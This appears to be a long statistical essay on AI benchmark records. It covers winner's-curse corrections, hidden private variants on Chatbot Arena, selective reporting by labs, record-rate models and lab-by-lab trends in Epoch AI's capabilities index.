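The fraction in brackets is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. The formula holds for every value of X, so it needs no further adjustment when X is the highest score.

Suppose 100 models average 80% on 500 tasks and their scores have a standard deviation of 3.0 points. The total variance is 9.0, of which noise accounts for 3.2, so the fraction due to real differences between models is 0.64. The best of the 100 would score about 87.5%. Shrinkage multiplies its 7.5-point lead over the average by 0.64, which lowers the estimate to 84.8%. That correction is 2.7 points, compared with 4.5 if all the models were equal, since the whole lead would then be noise.

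Møllersen and Holsbø adapted the James–Stein estimator, a shrinkage method, by choosing the amount of shrinkage that would make the observed record the expected one. They applied it to contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. In one contest, 3,558 teams predicted obesity risk on 13,840 test cases. The winning accuracy was 91.2%, which the method corrected to 90.5%. About a quarter of the teams had scored above the corrected figure. In another contest, on diseases of cassava leaves, the winner scored 91.3% and the runner-up 90.4%. No other team's score fell within the winner's 95% interval, and resampling the teams' scores did not usually produce a maximum that high, so luck among many entrants is unlikely to explain that record.

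Their largest correction is less convincing. It was for a contest to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, which scored each model on the probability that it ranks a random cancerous image above a random harmless one. The correction lowered the winner's score from 0.949 to 0.899, but almost two thirds of the entrants had scored above 0.899. If none of them were truly better than that, independent noise should have put at most about half of them above it. The calculation assumed independent errors, which Møllersen and Holsbø acknowledge overstates the bias. In their simulation of 1,000 equal classifiers, the method instead corrected too little, lowering the average record from 91.7% to 91.25% when the true score was 90%.

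Shrinkage gives a single estimate, but a record should also be reported with an interval. With 10 equal models and independent normal noise, the usual 95% interval contains the winner's true ability only 78% of the time (0.975¹⁰), and with 50 models only 28%. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) develops intervals that account for selecting the top scorer. The winner must have scored above the runner-up, so the paper's conditional method treats the winner's score as coming from a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score. The method finds the true ability for which the observed score would be the median of this truncated distribution, and it finds the ends of the interval in the same way from other percentiles.

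The examples below apply this to a record of 84% with a standard error of 1.8 points and independent errors.

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 80% | 84.0% |
| 82% | 83.6% |
| 83% | 82.3% |
| 83.8% | 73% |

A clear winner needs no correction, but in a near tie the conditional method gives an absurdly low estimate, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that the method's intervals can become infinitely long. An alternative is to make the intervals wide enough to cover all candidates at once. For 10 models they would be about ±5.0 points instead of the usual ±3.5, and they stay that wide even if one model is far ahead. Andrews and colleagues therefore proposed a hybrid, which uses the conditional method but keeps the answer within the wider interval. According to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), the hybrid interval stays slightly wider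 than the ordinary one even when the winner stands out, because the hybrid reserves part of its permitted error rate for the wider interval.

A newer approach adds a little randomness to the choice of winner, so that a close runner-up sometimes wins. In a simulated example in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that the intervals from an older conditional method were on average almost six times as long as theirs. They propose the approach for leaderboards, among other uses, but a leaderboard that used it would occasionally list the second-highest scorer as the winner.

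Shrinkage removes the bias only if the assumed distribution of true abilities is right. In simulations based on data about economic mobility in American neighbourhoods, Andrews and colleagues found that a standard form of shrinkage reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

These corrections require the number of attempts, and most also require every score, but labs rarely publish either. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how many attempts were hidden on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A formula similar to the one used for chess ratings turns the votes into scores. Developers could test unreleased models there under code names, and the public leaderboard showed only the models they released.

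Singh and colleagues counted the hidden models by sampling 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asking each model who had trained it. They traced 10 private variants to Google, 7 to Amazon and 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta's total rises to 43 if the leaderboard for image tasks is included. They could not identify another 14 models. Singh and colleagues consider the counts conservative because they cover only three months and leave out some specialised leaderboards.

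In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points higher than a single submission would on average. A summary box in the paper puts the gain at about 100 points for only 10 variants, which doesn't match the paper's account of the simulation. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, rejected claims of that size. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and adds that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

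Separating noise from real differences between variants resolves most of this disagreement. Singh and colleagues calculate that 3,000 votes leave a standard error of about 6.3 points. The best of 50 identical variants would then score 14 points too high (2.25 × 6.3), which is close to the operator's figure of 11. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, their scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than noise alone would produce. By the shrinkage formula, only about 3 of those 50 points would be winner's bias, and the other 47 would reflect real differences in which variants voters preferred.

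The operator therefore has a good argument that most of the simulated gain is not measurement error. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to the simulation, argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Even so, a developer with 20 tries can overtake a rival whose models are better on average but who gets only one try. The operator's first response stressed that it published scores only for released models, and the programmer Simon Willison objected that this did not address the problem.

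A variant can also please voters without being more capable. In a statement that Willison reproduced in April 2025, the leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was customised for human preference. The operator then added the publicly available version to the leaderboard. Choosing among such variants raises the score by selecting for style, and more votes would only measure that preference more precisely.

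Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live leaderboard. Two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine between them. LMArena correctly replied that the intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so their gap was ordinary noise. That noise is why submitting a second copy helps. If the intervals of about ±21 points are 95% intervals, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average.

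The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the leaderboard, had published a policy that allowed anonymous tests, private results and withdrawal. The policy did not explicitly state that a developer could test several variants at once, and the operator promised to add this. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge in their paper.

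The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, still let developers test several variants and receive the results privately. They mark the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model collects enough fresh votes after release. If the old votes still count, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would cut a winner's bias of 11 points to 6.6, and cutting it to 1 point would take 30,000 fresh votes. Scores based on fresh votes alone would have no winner's bias.

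### Checkpoints, effort settings and announcements

Labs can select in the same way on any benchmark, even without a leaderboard. Near the end of training, a lab usually has several candidate checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. According to Singh and colleagues, these tend to be similar overall but strong on different tasks, and a lab may choose which one to release based on a clear lead on a prominent leaderboard. The released model may be the best of them, but its score on the benchmark used to choose it will tend to be too high. Its scores on benchmarks not used in the choice don't have this bias, unless their errors are correlated with those of the benchmark that was used.

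Each effort setting a lab tests is another attempt. More reasoning often helps, so these attempts aren't equal, but the differences may be small near the top of the range. All settings are tested on the same tasks, so randomness between runs is the main thing that inflates the best score. If six settings were equally good and their scores varied between runs as much as DeepSWE-preview's did on SWE-bench Verified, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the best score would be 1.3 points too high on average. A lab can avoid this by choosing the setting before the test, or by rerunning the best-scoring setting and reporting only the new result.

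A lab can also select results after testing, when it decides which benchmarks to announce. Suppose a new model were exactly as good as the old leader on 20 benchmarks of 500 tasks each. If the errors were independent and each gap had a standard error of 1.8 points, the new model's largest lead would average 3.3 points, and at least one lead would have a 40% chance of looking significant at the 95% level. An announcement that featured only that benchmark would be accurate but give a false impression of progress. Publishing all 20 results would show leads and deficits that roughly cancel.

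Outsiders seldom know how many attempts a lab made, but they can calculate how many it would have needed. For the best of m equal attempts to have an even chance of exceeding x, F(x)^m must equal one half, so

m = ln(1/2)/ln F(x).

The table applies this to independent normal noise on the 500-task benchmark.

| Score above the models' true ability | In standard errors | Equal attempts needed for an even chance |
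|---|---|---|
| 3.6 points | 2 | 30 |
| 5.4 points | 3 | 513 |
| 7.2 points | 4 | about 22,000 |
| 8.9 points | 5 | about 2.4 million |

Shared errors would raise these numbers, because the attempts would differ less from one another. A lab can make about 30 attempts in private, as Meta did with its 27 variants, and automated searches over prompts and settings might reach several hundred. Tens of thousands of full test runs are much less plausible, so a gain of 7 points or more on such a benchmark probably has another cause, such as greater ability, tuning to the benchmark or a change in how the test was run.

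## How often records fall with and without progress

When models of equal ability keep attempting a benchmark, the best score continues to rise by chance, but new records become rarer. Rising ability can prevent this slowdown, and so can fast growth in the number of attempts. The timing of records can therefore rule out the explanation that they came from luck and a constant rate of attempts, but it often can't distinguish better models from more attempts.

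### Records among equal attempts

Number the attempts 1, 2, 3 and so on in the order they happened, and suppose they all have the same ability and the same noise. Attempt n is a record if it has the highest score of the first n. Nothing but their order distinguishes these n attempts, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. Therefore

record rate at attempt n = 1/n.

*Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (Franke, Wergen and Krug, 2010) compares this to shuffling sticks of different lengths, where the last of n sticks has a 1/n chance of being the longest. The 1/n chance doesn't depend on the shape of the noise, provided that ties are impossible. It also holds when attempts share errors, if every order of the scores remains equally likely, and when models differ in quality, if they are released in random order. It fails if later attempts tend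 to be better, or if they are merely noisier.

The first attempt always counts as a record, so the expected number of records in n attempts is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

or roughly ln n + 0.58. That gives 5.2 records in 100 attempts and 7.5 in 1,000. Whether attempt n is a record does not depend on the order of the earlier scores, so record events are independent and their variances add up. The variance is the sum of (1/k)(1 − 1/k) over all attempts, which gives a standard deviation of 1.9 records in 100 attempts.

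The waits between records also follow from the 1/n law. The chance that the record after n attempts still stands after N attempts is

n/(n + 1) × (n + 1)/(n + 2) × … × (N − 1)/N = n/N.

A record that stands after 10 attempts has an even chance of surviving to attempt 20, and one that stands after 100 has an even chance of surviving to attempt 200. The average wait for a new record is infinite because the chance of a very long wait shrinks too slowly.

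### Foster and Stuart's trend test

In 1954, the statisticians F. G. Foster and Alan Stuart used these facts to test for a trend. They counted both record highs and record lows, leaving out the first observation. If there is no trend, observation k is a new high with probability 1/k and a new low with probability 1/k. The difference between the two counts then averages zero and has variance

2 × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

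For 100 observations, the difference between the number of record highs and record lows has a standard deviation of 2.9, so six more highs than lows would be significant at the 95% level. Foster and Stuart also used the sum of the two counts to detect a growing spread, which produces more records in both directions.

The test works for any noise distribution. But it ignores the size of each change, so it can miss a trend that a regression on the scores would detect. It also needs the complete series, because a list of best scores contains no record lows.

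### Gaps between machine-learning records

In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, using results published up to November 2021. They modelled the size of the improvements and compared the time between records with the time expected if attempts came at a constant rate and did not get better on average.

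To explain why the gaps between records grow, Erdil and Sevilla start with a record in the top 10% of the distribution, which takes 10 attempts on average to beat. The new record will be in the top 5% on average, so the next one takes 20 attempts. Some new records land much higher than that, and Erdil and Sevilla prove that in the long run the gaps grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7, from one record to the next.

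The real gaps were roughly constant or grew slowly. Erdil and Sevilla did not test the mismatch statistically because they thought it was obvious from the plots. A rough calculation supports that judgment. The benchmark with the most improvements had 13. If its first gap had lasted a week, the thirteenth should have lasted about e¹² weeks, or 3,100 years.

Video-game speedruns, in which players try to finish a game as fast as possible, showed the same mismatch. So did most of the 171 record series from sport, games, biology and technology collected in *On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017). Technology records even tended to fall more often over time.

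These findings rule out equal attempts at a constant rate. They leave open whether ability rose, the number of attempts grew, or both.

### Steady progress

In the linear drift model, each attempt is better than the last by a fixed amount c, on average. Attempt n scores

X = Y + cn,

where Y is a random part with the same distribution every time. For AI models, Y includes real differences between models released at about the same time, as well as measurement noise. Rocco Ballerini and Sidney Resnick introduced the model in the 1980s for sports records, and climate researchers later used it for record temperatures.

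The record rate has an exact formula when Y follows a Gumbel distribution, one of the three limit types in the extreme value theorem. If b is its scale, then

P(Y ≤ y) = F(y) = exp(−e^(−y/b)).

Let q = exp(−c/b). The probability that a random part is below y + ci is then F(y) to the power qⁱ. If attempt n has random part y, it is a record when, for every i from 1 to n − 1, the attempt i places earlier had a random part below y + ci. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a record, which is F(y) to the power q + q² + … + q^(n−1).

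It remains to average over y. F(y) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the average of uˢ over that range is 1/(1 + s). So

record rate at attempt n = 1/(1 + q + q² + … + q^(n−1)) = (1 − q)/(1 − qⁿ).

As n grows, qⁿ vanishes and the rate settles at

1 − exp(−c/b).

In the long run, about 9.5% of attempts set records if c is a tenth of b, and 63% do if c equals b. With no drift, q is 1 and the formula gives 1/n again.

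For other distributions, the record rate still levels off above zero if c is positive and the random part has a finite mean, but the level depends on the upper tail. Franke and colleagues found that a small drift raises the record rate much less when the tail is heavy than when scores have an upper limit. So the record rate alone is not enough to calculate how fast ability is rising.

### Growing effort

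Records also keep falling if models don't improve on average but the number of attempts grows, for example because more labs compete. Mark Yang modelled this in 1975 with a population that multiplies by a factor L each period. By symmetry, the chance that the best attempt so far comes from the latest period equals that period's share of all attempts:

Lⁿ/(L + L² + … + Lⁿ) = 1/(1 + 1/L + 1/L² + … + 1/L^(n−1)).

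As n grows, this tends to 1 − 1/L, whatever the distribution of scores.

If attempts double every period, a record falls in half of all periods. Slower growth produces far fewer records. If the number of athletes grew by 2% a year, it would grow by about 8% between one Olympic Games and the next, and a given event would have a new record at only about 8% of Games. Berdahl and colleagues report that Yang concluded population growth was not the main reason Olympic records fell so quickly.

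### Why best scores alone cannot separate the two

The two formulas are identical if q = 1/L, which means

L = exp(c/b).

For Gumbel scores, the whole series of best scores also has the same distribution in both cases. The best of k equal attempts scores y or less with probability

F(y)^k = exp(−k × e^(−y/b)) = exp(−e^(−(y − b ln k)/b)).

This is the distribution of a single attempt moved up by b ln k. If k grows by a factor L each period, the best score rises by b ln L per period, exactly as it would if ability rose by c = b ln L each period and the number of attempts stayed the same.

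| Growth in attempts per period (L) | Equivalent progress per period (c) | Long-run record rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.10b | 9% |
| 1.5 | 0.41b | 33% |
| 2 | 0.69b | 50% |
| 10 | 2.30b | 90% |

If scores are normally distributed, each doubling of attempts adds less to the best score than the one before, so growing effort would produce a flattening curve, while steady progress would produce a straight line. This difference is useful only if we know the shape of the distribution's tail and how fast attempts grew.

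Another possible clue is whether records cluster. Berdahl and colleagues suggest that one record makes another more likely under steady drift, and less likely when the spread of scores grows. They count a growing population as an example of the second case. They add that this clue is hard to use without data on failed attempts. The pattern isn't reliable even in theory. With Gumbel noise, records under steady drift are independent. In simulations with several other distributions, Franke and colleagues found that one record made another less likely, while *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables* (2011) describes conditions in which one record makes another more likely.

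The scores of models that set no record are more informative. The typical score rises along with the best one if ability is rising, but stays the same while the best one rises if only the number of attempts is growing.

In athletics, *Comparing and forecasting performances in different events of athletics* (Godsey, 2012) uses such data to estimate the upper tail of each event, from lists that typically contain more than 1,000 top performances. Godsey then calculated how often athletes should beat a given mark. One example is Usain Bolt's 100-metre record of 9.58 seconds in 2009. In 2008, three men had already run 9.72 or faster, which was faster than the 2007 world record. These times make it more plausible that sprinters in general were getting faster, which a list of records alone could not show.

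### Economic growth as a search for records

More attempts can also bring real progress. If the attempts use different training methods, and some methods truly work better than others, the best of a larger number will usually be better.

Economists have used this idea to explain productivity growth. In Samuel Kortum's model (1997), researchers draw production techniques at random and keep the best. Improvements become harder to find, so finding them at a steady rate takes more and more research. This matched US data, in which the number of patents stayed roughly constant while research employment rose sharply.

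Charles Jones (2021) proposed a reason attempts might grow fast enough. If any subset of N ingredients is a possible recipe, there are 2^N recipes, and each new ingredient doubles that number. If researchers could test them all, each new ingredient would have a 50% chance of producing a record, since half of all recipes would contain it.

Erdil and Sevilla object that such models explain too little, because anyone who can choose both the tail of the distribution and the growth in attempts can reproduce any series of records. The objection is right when best scores are the only data, but it is weaker when someone measures the attempts independently. Kortum's account includes a claim about research employment, which statisticians can count. For AI, the corresponding data would be the number of training runs and experiments, which labs mostly keep private.

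### Counting records in the ECI

The ECI list includes models that set no record, so both comparisons are possible. Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 contain 226 models released from GPT-4 in March 2023 to 13 August 2026. Of these, 18 set a record at release, counting reasoning and non-reasoning models together and at most one record a day. If every order of the scores had been equally likely, the expected number of records would have been 6.0, with a standard deviation of 2.1.

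| Period | Models | Records | Expected records | Median ECI | Highest ECI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–December 2023 | 46 | 1 | 4.4 | 104.4 | 126.2 |
| 2024 | 62 | 6 | 0.8 | 122.5 | 142.7 |
| 2025 | 60 | 7 | 0.4 | 142.1 | 155.1 |
| January to mid-August 2026 | 58 | 4 | 0.3 | 152.1 | 162.5 |

The shortfall in 2023 comes from starting the count with GPT-4, an exceptionally strong model. From 2024 onwards there were 17 records, against fewer than 2 expected without progress. Foster and Stuart's test supports the same conclusion. After GPT-4, the list has 17 record highs and 2 record lows, a difference of 15 with a standard deviation of 3.2.

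The waits between records didn't lengthen either. After GPT-4's lead, which lasted about a year, the next eight records stood for 58 days on average, and the eight after those for 46. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the median time at the top at about seven weeks, which matches the September data.

More releases alone can't explain this, because the 1/n law already accounts for the number of releases. The median also rose by 48 points, which would not happen if developers were drawing more models from an unchanging pool. Part of that rise reflects a change in which models are listed, since the 2023 entries include many small open models. But even the lowest-scoring 2026 model, Gemma 4 31B at 142.4, scored higher than every listed model released before December 2024.

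Private variants are harder to exclude, because they can raise the scores of all released models. If every release were the best of the same number of equally good variants, the 1/n law would still hold for the releases, so extra records would require that number to grow. If it grew by a factor of L from each release to the next, the long-run record rate would be 1 − 1/L. From January 2024 to June 2026, 17 of 160 releases (10.6%) set records. To produce that rate, the number of variants would have to grow by 12% with each release, or about 60 million times over 160 releases. Selection among equally good variants may have inflated individual scores, but it cannot plausibly have produced this series.

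The record count doesn't show how fast ability rose, partly because many of the releases had little chance of setting a record. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 54 releases in a row set no record, and most of them were small or cheap models. If every release had a 10.6% chance of setting a record, the chance of 54 in a row without one would be about 0.2%. Leaving out small or cheap models would lower the number of records expected by chance and raise the record rate among the rest.

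### The gap after June 2026

Claude Fable 5 set the last record in the September data, on 9 June 2026. The next 20 releases, up to 13 August, set none. If the earlier record rate of 10.6% still held, the chance of such a run would be

(1 − 0.106)²⁰ = 11%.

That is weak evidence of a slowdown, particularly if someone noticed the gap first and calculated its probability afterwards. Four of the 17 earlier waits were longer than the 65 days from 9 June to 13 August. The probability would fall below 5% only after 27 releases without a record, which would take about three and a half months at the 2026 pace of releases.

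Newer data clearly show that the gap was temporary, despite the shifting scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that GPT-6 Astra had taken the lead and that by late October its score had moved from Lee's figure of 166 to 169, level with Claude Opus 5.5. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set another record on 9 November with 174.

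### Measurement error and rounding

Measurement error does not change the expected number of records among attempts of equal ability, because the 1/n law holds for any amount of noise. When ability is rising, however, more noise makes records rarer. If ability rises by 1 point per attempt, the long-run record rate is 63% for Gumbel noise of scale 1 and 18% for scale 5. A noisy benchmark can therefore make progress look stalled.

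Unequal noise can also distort the count. Among equally able models, the one with the noisiest score is the most likely to score highest or lowest. ECI intervals vary a good deal in width. Qwen3-Max, for example, has an estimate of 143.8 and a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8, so the upper end is more than 7 points above the record at the time.

Rounding creates ties, and a tie does not count as a record under the usual definition. Suppose that the chance of exceeding a high score falls by a factor exp(−h) with each rounding step. Among many equal attempts, rounding then multiplies the record rate by about

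(1 − exp(−h))/h.

For models with a true success rate of 80% on a 500-task benchmark, h is about 0.3 around the hundredth attempt if scores are exact to a single task, and ties remove about 15% of records. If the leaderboard rounds to whole percentage points, each step covers five tasks and ties remove about half of the records.

In the ECI list, rounding to whole points reduces the number of records from 18 to 16, because GPT-5 Pro then ties with GPT-5 at 150 and Claude Fable 5 ties with GPT-5.5 Pro at 162. Rounding can also exaggerate a lead. It turns the 0.45-point gap between o3 and o3-pro into a full point, from 147 to 148.

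A stricter count that ignored leads of less than 1 point would remove Claude 3 Opus, o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, leaving 14 records. That is still more than twice the 6.0 expected among equal attempts, even though the 6.0 includes records set by any margin. The conclusion that scores rose over time therefore does not depend on those four doubtful records.

Instead of using a cut-off, one could estimate the probability that each model is truly better than all its predecessors and add up these probabilities. A narrow lead would then count as a fraction of a record, and small revisions to the data would change the total only slightly. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a step towards this, a new version of Epoch AI's index that allows direct comparisons between models. Bogaart and colleagues report that it gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of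 being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, although their rounded scores had been equal in October.

Such probabilities still depend on how the index handles perfect scores. In the ECI formula, an expected score of 100% would require infinite capability, so perfect scores are clipped to a value below 100%. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of this value affects the results. This matters most for the strongest models, which get the most perfect scores and set the records.

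## Selection across labs

The industry's frontier curve is the highest of several labs' own frontier curves. If A₁(t), …, A_k(t) are the best scores that k labs have reached by time t, the industry curve is

F(t) = max[A₁(t), …, A_k(t)].

The industry curve can bend when a new lab takes the lead, even if no lab's rate of improvement changes. The curve can also hide a speedup, because a lab that is behind doesn't affect it until that lab takes the lead.

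### How overtaking bends the curve

Suppose Lab A starts with a score of 120 and gains 4 points a year, while Lab B starts at 110 and gains 8.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 120 | 124 | 128 | 132 | 136 | 140 |
| Lab B | 110 | 118 | 126 | 134 | 142 | 150 |
| Industry frontier | 120 | 124 | 128 | 134 | 142 | 150 |
| Gain on previous year | – | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

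When Lab B takes the lead halfway through the third year, the industry's pace doubles to 8 points a year, even though neither lab has sped up. An analyst who fitted separate lines to the early and late records would be right to forecast 8 points a year from then on, but wrong to look for a discovery around year 3 that made research faster.

If each lab's scores rise in a straight line, a lab can only overtake the leader if its line is steeper. The frontier, which is the best score from any lab at a given time, therefore gets steeper whenever the leader changes. This can make progress appear to accelerate, but never to slow down. Noise spreads each bend in the frontier over a longer period, because when two labs are nearly level, the higher of their two scores tends to be too high.

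A single lab can also drive the trend in an industry total. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that AI revenue seems to be accelerating because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow to the field's rate now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

### More labs, release dates and announcements

More frequent releases divide the same progress into more records. In the linear drift model with Gumbel noise of scale b, suppose ability rises by C points a year and labs release n models a year. Each release then improves on the last by C/n on average, so in the long run

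records per year = n × (1 − exp(−C/(nb))).

With C = 14 and b = 2, four releases a year produce 3.3 records with an average gain of 4.2 points. Twelve releases produce 5.3 records with an average gain of 2.6 points, and weekly releases produce 6.5 with an average gain of 2.1. Ability rises by 14 points a year in all three cases.

Additional labs also raise the curve itself, by b ln k for k equally able labs. With b = 2, going from one lab to two lifts the frontier by 1.4 points. This one-time rise looks like a small jump. The slope stays higher only while the number of labs keeps growing.

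Record-setters used to be more varied. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, studied about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks from the website Papers With Code. They grouped the researchers and institutions behind the corresponding papers into communities, and found that communities were more likely to improve on the best score if they persevered, spanned several institutions and mixed universities with companies. In the ECI data, by contrast, OpenAI set 13 of the 18 records from GPT-4 onwards, Anthropic set 3 and Google DeepMind 2. With so few labs setting records, a change at one of them can change the shape of the whole curve.

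Records are dated by release, which may come months after the lab finished the model. A constant delay only shifts the curve to the right, but a changing delay alters its slope. If a lab cut its delay from six months to three over the course of a year, it would appear to progress 25% faster during that year and then return to its old pace. If it held back several models and released them together, the curve would show a flat stretch followed by a jump.

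Labs hold strong models back. Lifland (2026) notes in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) refers to an internal Anthropic model that scores 186.3 on the company's own version of the ECI. The best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend on that scale at about 29 points a year, so the gap is just under three months of progress.

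Progress can also arrive all at once because the research was held up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests this explains the sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once in early 2026. The argument relies on public remarks and outside estimates, and gw offers it as the default explanation until someone finds a better one, without claiming that it is definitely true.

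Selective announcements can also let several labs claim a lead at the same time. Suppose four labs test equally capable models on the same ten benchmarks, with independent noise. Each lab has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of leading on at least one benchmark, and there is a 78% chance that all four can truthfully advertise a first place. An index reduces this effect by combining results, but less so for models with few scores. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* rates models with as few as four benchmark results.

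### OpenAI's speed-up in 2024

The ECI frontier began rising faster in 2024, and Epoch AI's comparison of curve fits links the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that the acceleration came from one lab, OpenAI. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled, which carried it past its rivals, and for a while its trend was almost the same as the industry's. Anthropic's pace showed no such change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either lab sped up, so it was also faster after both had, and it caught up.

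The argument matters because many people attribute Anthropic's recent pace to AI agents that help with research. If the frontier's speed had doubled twice, it would now be four times the original speed, and it isn't. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's change couldn't be the same one OpenAI went through earlier, when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason by rewarding successful answers.

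Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 can be used to check this. Each slope below comes from a straight-line fit to the models that beat their own lab's previous best.

| Lab | Period | Models | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mar 2023 – Aug 2024 | 4 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | Sep 2024 – Apr 2026 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Anthropic | Jul 2023 – Jun 2024 | 4 | 10.7 |
| Anthropic | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | 5 | 12.4 |
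| Anthropic | Nov 2025 – Jun 2026 | 5 | 18.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Dec 2023 – May 2024 | 2 | 24.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Sep 2024 – Nov 2025 | 6 | 18.9 |
| Google DeepMind | Feb – Aug 2026 | 2 | 5.2 |

The data support the 2024 part of the argument well. OpenAI's slope rose sharply in September 2024, while Anthropic's hardly changed and Google DeepMind's, if anything, fell. OpenAI's later slope also matches the industry frontier's 14 points a year, and OpenAI set 10 of the 13 reasoning-model records on that frontier.

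The size of OpenAI's speed-up is much less certain. The table suggests a factor of seven, but the early slope depends heavily on GPT-4's March 2023 score of 126.2, which has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 121.9. Starting from that version would raise the early slope to 6.6 points a year and reduce the speed-up to a factor of about two, which is the figure nostalgebraist gives.

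The frontier would have bent upwards even without OpenAI's speed-up. It rose by 2.3 points a year from March 2023 to June 2024. Without the OpenAI models released from September 2024 onwards, it still rises by 15.3 points a year between that month and June 2026. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already on steep curves but had started far below GPT-4, so much of this bend is the overtaking effect. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, fits that reading. It dated the change to April 2024, shortly after Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 and five months before the first reasoning model.

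Deleting models from a table can't show what would have happened without them. OpenAI's rivals may have built their own reasoning models partly because OpenAI had shown that the method worked. Their largest gains in this period look like delayed copies of OpenAI's. OpenAI's best score rose by 7.6 points with o1-mini in September 2024. Anthropic's rose by 7.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model in the data, in February 2025, and Google DeepMind's rose by 8.4 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025.

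### Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025

That earlier gain weakens the claim that reasoning explains Anthropic's change in late 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out nine months before the slope increased. The claim could still be true if Anthropic scaled up its reinforcement learning only later, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell when it did.

The September data also give weaker evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's slope rose by about half, from 12.4 to 18.5 points a year, but the five later models scatter so widely around their line that the later slope has a standard error of about 4.5. Without Claude Fable 5, the later slope falls to 14.3. Newer scores suggest that the slope doubled. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, 24 points above Claude Opus 4.5 almost a year earlier, or about 25 points a year. However, the two scores come from different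 versions of the index, because Barry's new method took effect between them.

The data weigh somewhat against the idea that each lab sped up only once. OpenAI's main models, excluding its Pro, mini and coding variants, gained 8.0 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and 13.6 points a year from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. This is weak evidence, because each slope is based on four models and the dividing line could easily have been chosen after seeing the scores. But if both labs did speed up in late 2025, a shared cause becomes more plausible.

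In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. METR thinks AI research assistance probably accounts for most of the change, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) proposes comparing labs to test whether AI assistance nearly doubled Anthropic's pace. If it did, OpenAI should have benefited greatly too, since its models are not far behind Anthropic's. OpenAI's own figures show that researchers' use of coding tools has grown roughly tenfold since July 2026, yet the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. This is evidence against a large effect, although AI assistance could also speed up research by helping researchers choose better experiments without running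 more of them.

Anthropic's curve could also combine a jump with a smaller acceleration. dprkay used Claude to redraw METR's chart of Anthropic's index in several ways, such as with public models only or with a separate line for each model family. The scores fitted quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for the new models to affect research raised the factor to 1.69.

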